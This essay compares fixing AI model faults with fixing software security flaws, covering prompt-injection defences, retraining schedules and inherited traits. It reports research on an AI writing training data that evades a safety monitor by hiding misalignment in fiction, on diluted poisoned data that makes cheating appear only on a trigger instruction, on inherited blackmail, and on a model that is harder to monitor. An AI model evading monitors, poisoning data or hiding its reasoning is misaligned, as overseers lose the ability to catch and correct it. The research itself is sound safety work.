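In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) tested a system of this kind. One model sees only the user's request and plans the steps. A second model reads the untrusted text but can't use tools. Ordinary code tracks where each piece of information came from and blocks forbidden actions, such as sending a private document to an address found in a stranger's email. The system completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an unprotected one. It can guarantee that certain attacks fail, but a stranger's email could still cause the second model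 to write a misleading summary.

The difference of seven percentage points means the protected system failed at about one in twelve of the tasks the other could do. Developers might reject that loss of capability because customers want capable assistants and can't see the added safety. The problem is therefore partly a lack of knowledge and partly the same preference for features that kept strict access rules out of early Windows. The NCSC fears that companies will build AI into most of their applications before they deal with the danger, as they did with databases, and suffer a similar wave of break-ins.

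### Incentive or inability?

An AI developer that fixes only the publicised case may lack a reason to do more, or may not know how. These problems need different remedies, because lawsuits and audits can change a developer's incentive to prevent failures but can't provide a method for preventing them if none exists yet.

The flattering update resulted mainly from OpenAI's priorities. The company knew about sycophancy and had researchers working on related problems. It could have measured the tendency before the launch, and within days of the rollback it promised to do so in future. With GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI had the tests and enough reason to act on them, but evidently could not make the model safe enough in time for October. Grok is harder to classify because xAI could have tested its new instructions on hostile posts before using them publicly, but may not have known how to make Grok 4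 resist whatever it found on the web.

No published study appears to measure how strongly publicity affects what AI developers fix. Researchers were able to measure this for software because they had the dates of disclosures and patches, but AI developers rarely publish comparable dates. A reporting system like the one Longpre and colleagues propose would make such a study possible.

Researchers could already run a simpler test. When a failure goes viral, they could write 100 other prompts that should provoke the same behaviour and try them before and after the developer's correction. Suppose the model fails on 30% of them at first. If the rate then drops to 2%, the developer has dealt with most of the tendency. If the publicised prompt now works properly but the rate is still 28%, the developer has patched one case. The test wouldn't show why, since a developer with no general remedy would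 get the same result as one that hadn't tried to find one. Running the prompts on several companies' models would help, because if one company's model rarely fails, its competitors could probably have done better too.

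## Does training a new model give AI developers a chance to rebuild?

Windows still contains C and C++ code from decades ago, and each patch leaves nearly all of it in place. An AI model's behaviour comes instead from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and AI developers release models with new weights every few months. A developer that is going to train a new model anyway could arguably include a class-level change, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data, and pay only for the change itself.

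The argument depends on how much of a new model is actually new.

### New models on old bases

In pretraining, a model starts with random weights and learns to predict a vast amount of text. The result is called a base model. In Kantrowitz's April 2026 interview, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman says the model then practises solving problems through reinforcement learning, and further training shapes its behaviour and makes it easier to use. Both steps count as post-training here. A company can post-train one base model many times and sell each result under a new version number.

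OpenAI seems to have gone almost two years without completing a successful full-scale pretraining run for a new, broadly deployed frontier model. *TPUv7*, a November 2025 report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, said the last such run was for GPT-4o, released in May 2024 (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025). The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5* seems to conflict with this, because it dates the gap from GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025.

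The words "broadly deployed" probably explain the difference. GPT-4.5 was a very large model, and OpenAI priced it accordingly. *GPT-4.5*, a web page of technical notes, lists the price for developers as $75 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $150 per million of output, compared with $5 and $15 for GPT-4o. OpenAI stopped offering GPT-4.5 to developers that July.

| OpenAI model | Released | New pretraining? |
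|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Yes, but OpenAI soon withdrew it from developers |
| GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3-Codex and 5.4 | August 2025 to early 2026 | Apparently not |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | OpenAI has not said |

Brockman confirmed the entry for GPT-5.5 by calling it "a new base" that drew on about two years of research. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) dates its release to 23 April, a week after Anthropic launched its latest model.

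GPT-6 Astra likely has a new base model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* mentions "big bets across pre-training", and OpenAI calls the training run its largest ever. But Brockman declined to discuss the model's internal details when asked whether it was a new pretrain in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. If the base is new, it followed the previous one by less than five months, whereas GPT-5.5 came about 14 months after GPT-4.5.

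Other companies follow different schedules. Google's November 2025 documentation for Gemini 3 Pro states that the model is not a modification of an earlier one. Patel and colleagues treat the model as proof that Google could do frontier pretraining on its own chips. Anthropic doesn't usually say which of its Claude models share a base model.

Developers therefore release new versions far more often than they get a chance to change pretraining. A customer who moved from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 got several rounds of new post-training, but probably on the same pretrained model.

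### What a large run costs

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* reports plans to bring 400,000 online for later work. OpenAI has not published the cost. If each chip costs $3 an hour, a 90-day run would cost about $650 million on 100,000 chips and $2.6 billion on 400,000. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million.

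Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University explains in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that companies have to divide their computing power between pretraining, post-training and inference (running finished models for customers). In the period he describes, this trade-off favored other uses over pretraining. Companies also lacked enough chips in one place to do a very large pretraining run efficiently.

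A class-level change can still be cheap next to the run. For example, a developer can use a small model to decide which text to leave out. Researchers who tested this method used a classifier with 224 million parameters (another word for weights). By a common rule of thumb, a model needs about 2 operations per parameter to read each token, and about 6 to learn from it:

```
Reading with the classifier:              2 × 0.224 billion = 0.448 billion operations per token
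Training a 100-billion-parameter model:   6 × 100 billion   = 600 billion operations per token
Extra cost of filtering:                  0.448 ÷ 600       = 0.07%
```

For a $650 million run, that is about half a million dollars. Harder subjects may need a larger classifier, and the developer also has to pay for experiments to find out how the filter affects the finished model. But the hopeful argument is right that the extra computing costs very little once the developer has decided to train.

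For a large run, managers may also prefer to reuse a training method that worked last time, because the company loses months of work on its most expensive machines if an untested change spoils the model.

### What the new model inherits

A developer needs much more than weights to produce a model, and it can reuse most of the rest for the next one. For instance, it can reuse reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning.

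| Part | Further post-training | New pretraining | How an old fault could return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Adjusts the old ones | Starts again | The base keeps what it learned |
| Pretraining text | Stays the same | Developer can change it | The same text teaches the same habit |
| Example answers written by earlier models | Developer can change them | Developer can change them | The new model imitates the old one |
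| Reward models and practice tasks | Developer can change them | Developer can change them | Training rewards the same mistake |
| Tests before release | Developer can change them | Developer can change them | The tests miss the same fault |
| Standing instructions and product design | Developer can change them | Developer can change them | The product calls for the same behaviour |

A developer must train a new base model to replace the weights or the pretraining text. It could change everything else at any release, and it could also keep everything else the same when it trains a new base model. The reward signal that made GPT-4o flatter people in April 2025 would have favoured flattery in a new base model too.

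The example answers are especially important because they can pass on behaviour that nobody chose. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns from examples of good answers, often written by an earlier "teacher" model. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports that most of Gemini's safety-relevant behaviour seems to come from pretraining and this fine-tuning together, rather than from reinforcement learning. The researchers did not expect this result and do not claim it applies to other companies' models.

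In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026), the same team then examined three "hereditary traits" that Gemini had apparently picked up from its teacher model: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test. The obvious remedy, deleting the examples that show the trait, often worked badly.

To find out why, Engels and Nanda compared the fine-tuning of Gemini with that of Olmo, an openly published model. For some small sets of prompts, deleting the examples did not remove the date confusion or the blackmail, but having a different teacher answer the same prompts did. Negative emotion depended less on the teacher. They still don't know which features of the remaining examples pass on the traits.

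This is a serious difficulty for anyone who hopes to rebuild. A programmer can search a codebase for hand-built database queries and know what to replace, but Engels and Nanda could not identify the training examples responsible even though they had access to them.

Subliminal learning, one known way for traits to pass from one model to another, depends on reusing an old base. A student model can pick up a trait from a teacher's answers even when the answers have nothing to do with that trait. Anthropic published a theorem that explains the effect, but it applies only if the teacher and student began with the same weights. A new base with fresh random weights should be much less exposed to subliminal learning.

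A new model could still pick up misalignment from its training data. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes tests on two families of open models, Qwen and Llama, after an AI filter had removed bad answers from the training data. Misalignment transferred most strongly when a model from the misaligned teacher's family had written the data, but the transfer was still substantial when a model from another family had written it.

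AI developers are also giving earlier models a larger part in training new ones. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Astra is the first OpenAI model for which other models did a significant part of the supervision. Starting from a new base model won't remove a blind spot that those supervisors share.

Inheriting behaviour from an earlier model can also help. Engels and Nanda point out that once a developer has trained a teacher model to behave well, passing that behaviour on to later models is easier than filtering out bad behaviour.

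### Data that passes inspection

Developers screen training data for harmful content, partly to stop faults from spreading in this way. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested how much a screen can miss. They instructed Anthropic's model Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned without alerting a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses. Claude could practise against the monitor without limit, and with enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play.

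The test deliberately favoured the attacker. Nobody writing ordinary training data has practised evading the monitor, and Anthropic has other defences. The result therefore shows only that passing the screen doesn't prove a dataset is safe, not that real datasets contain such material. The gap is also worrying because it occurs in fiction, which is common in pretraining text.

A dataset that was harmless in one model may also do harm in the next. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained on examples of cheating, each of which began with an instruction that the only goal was to pass the grading script. The model gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, no more than before training. When the researchers added clean examples without that instruction, until only 20% of the mixture was poisoned, the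 rate rose to 16% for requests that began with the instruction. It did not change for ordinary requests, so a normal test would have missed the problem.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that when every example contains the instruction, training doesn't teach the model to connect the cheating with it. On their account, the clean examples supply the contrast, so the model learns to misbehave only when it sees the instruction.

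These were small models and datasets built for the purpose. But a developer that reuses its last model's dataset and inspects only the additions could miss this kind of interaction. To catch it, the developer would have to test the whole mixture each time.

### What filtering at the start can do

The best evidence for rebuilding comes from experiments that changed the pretraining text. The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) summarises two.

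*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, a paper partly from Anthropic, tried to produce models that knew little medicine but plenty of biology. Medicine was a stand-in for knowledge a developer might want to remove, such as how to make a biological weapon. One method deleted whole documents about medicine. Another kept the documents but removed only the medical words and phrases, or stopped the model from learning to predict them.

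For the largest models in the study, removing individual tokens from the training data set medical ability back as much as a 7,000-fold cut in training compute would. Removing whole documents had the effect of about a 30-fold cut. When the researchers tried to teach the knowledge back, the filtering held up ten times better than an "unlearning" method applied after training. This is a clear advantage over later correction, especially for models that people can download and retrain.

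The largest of these models had 1.8 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Medical text is also easier to recognise than research that could help make either a vaccine or a weapon. A more capable model might also piece the knowledge together from the few passages that filtering misses.

Filtering can also remove knowledge that customers want, whereas parameterised queries prevented SQL injection without making databases less useful. Brockman told Stratechery that about 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT, so OpenAI is unlikely to remove medicine from a real product. A developer that filters out virology will lose some legitimate biologists as customers, which brings back the old preference for features over safety.

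*Alignment Pretraining* tested whether text about AI affects how a model behaves. Its researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and varied only what the text said about AI systems. They then gave the models multiple-choice questions about deception, seeking power and similar conduct:

| Pretraining text about AI | Misaligned choices before post-training |
|---|---|
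| Left as it was | 45% |
| Removed | 31% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% |

The extra documents made up only about 1% of the text. After identical post-training, models trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose misaligned answers 9% of the time, compared with 34% for models trained on the unfiltered text. Their scores on ability tests fell by two to four percentage points on average. The effect may be smaller in practice, because a multiple-choice answer is weak evidence of what a model would do with real tools, and the researchers trained each version only once. The post-training also didn't target the kinds of misbehaviour they measured.

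Most of the benefit appeared even when the researchers added the documents only in the last 10% of pretraining. If this holds for large models, a developer wouldn't need to restart from random weights. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes something similar with a much more capable model, Gemini 3 Flash. Researchers trained it on documents about traits they wanted it to have, then on conversations that showed those traits. The conversations were effective, and the traits carried over to unfamiliar situations.

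A new base model matters most when developers want to remove knowledge. They can improve a model's conduct later and more often, so the long gaps between new base models are less of an obstacle than they seem.

### Fixes that get lost

Joel Spolsky warned that a team that rewrites a program throws away years of small bug fixes. Developers who train a new base model similarly lose every correction they made by post-training the old one, unless they kept the data and tests and apply them again. Even then, a correction may work differently on a model that has learned different things.

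One safety property can improve while another declines, as happened with Astra. In OpenAI's tests after the Hugging Face break-in, Astra never went beyond its authorised target, whereas its predecessor often did. But OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight. Developers watch for bad intentions partly by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, which works only if the reasoning reveals what the model is doing.

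Axios reports that OpenAI called the decline serious, although Astra still seemed to have trouble hiding the reasoning it needs for complex tasks. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company would have to strengthen its monitoring, perhaps by getting models to write out more of their reasoning or by examining their internal activity. OpenAI released the model anyway. Everyone could see that Astra was better at using a computer, but no customer would have noticed the decline.

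A fix can also fail when the base model stays the same, because each round of post-training changes the weights again. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes improvements that AI agents achieved through post-training, but it does not test whether those improvements last through the extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks that a model meant for customers would normally go through.

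Sometimes a fault that seems fixed is still there. Training a model on a narrow bad habit, such as cheating on programming tasks, can make it misbehave much more widely. The April issue of *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) covers research on three common remedies: mixing in harmless data, further training on good behaviour, and telling the model during training that the task calls for the bad habit. With all three, the wider misbehaviour disappeared on the standard test but came back when a prompt resembled the original training.

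Software engineers guard against this with regression tests, which check after every change that old bugs haven't returned. Bun's port to Rust was possible because its tests worked on both versions. AI developers can build similar sets of tests, and OpenAI added tests for sycophancy in 2025. But a software test usually checks for one exact result, while a test of a model samples a few hundred conversations out of billions. If a fault appears once in 10,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it.

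### Customers who want the old model

Some users want to keep an old model even when a better one is available. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users protested, and some described it as losing a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days. Altman admitted that the company had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities, even though GPT-5 did better in most ways.

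The following week, OpenAI made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" because users had found it too formal. The company said its tests showed no increase in sycophancy. Still, the episode shows how customers can pass a habit from an old model to a new one. GPT-5 had new weights, but within eight days users who liked the old model had influenced how the new one talked.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after a six-month delay. The company said that only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day by then, though that could still be hundreds of thousands of people. Windows customers, by comparison, stayed with old versions for many years. OpenAI runs the model on its own computers and can switch it off, which Microsoft could not do with a copy of Windows on a customer's computer.

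A more practical reason for businesses to keep an old model is the work of retesting their prompts on a new one. Suppose a company uses 200 carefully worded prompts and needs two hours to retest each. Five new models a year would require 2,000 hours of retesting, roughly a full-time employee's work. OpenAI and its competitors therefore let developers choose a version that doesn't change, faults included, until its retirement date.

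These versions don't last long. The Next Web reports that OpenAI planned to retire GPT-5.2 Thinking from ChatGPT on 5 June 2026, about six months after its launch. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Claims We're in the AGI Era With Release of GPT-6 Astra* notes that GPT-6 followed GPT-5.6 by about two months. Lock-in is therefore a much weaker explanation for lasting faults in AI than it was in software, except for models that people have downloaded, which nobody can retire.

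### New data and new code

Android's engineers left most of the old code in place and wrote new code in safer languages. An AI developer could try a similar approach with its training data by holding every new dataset to a stricter standard and gradually replacing the old ones. If each release replaced 30% of the remaining original examples, about 12% of the originals would be left after six releases.

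Replacing training data is less reliable than replacing code, partly because new examples can pick up traits from the old model that wrote them, while new Rust code doesn't pick up memory-safety bugs from the C++ code next to it. If the old model wrote all the replacements, the developer could have an entirely new dataset and the same fault. To avoid this, the developer would need the new examples to come from people or from a teacher model without the fault, as when Engels and Nanda switched teachers.

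Each fix to Android's old code removed a bug for good, but an old dataset improves only if somebody traces a failure back to it, and developers often can't. They usually see the failure in the finished model and correct it there, so the data that caused it can still be used to train the next model.

A developer could test how much a new model inherits from its teacher model by training two small models from the same base. One would train on the usual teacher's answers, and the other on a different teacher's answers to the same prompts. If a fault appears only in the first, the developer should change the teacher before the next large training run. If it appears in both, the cause is more likely to be in the base, the prompts or something the two teachers share.
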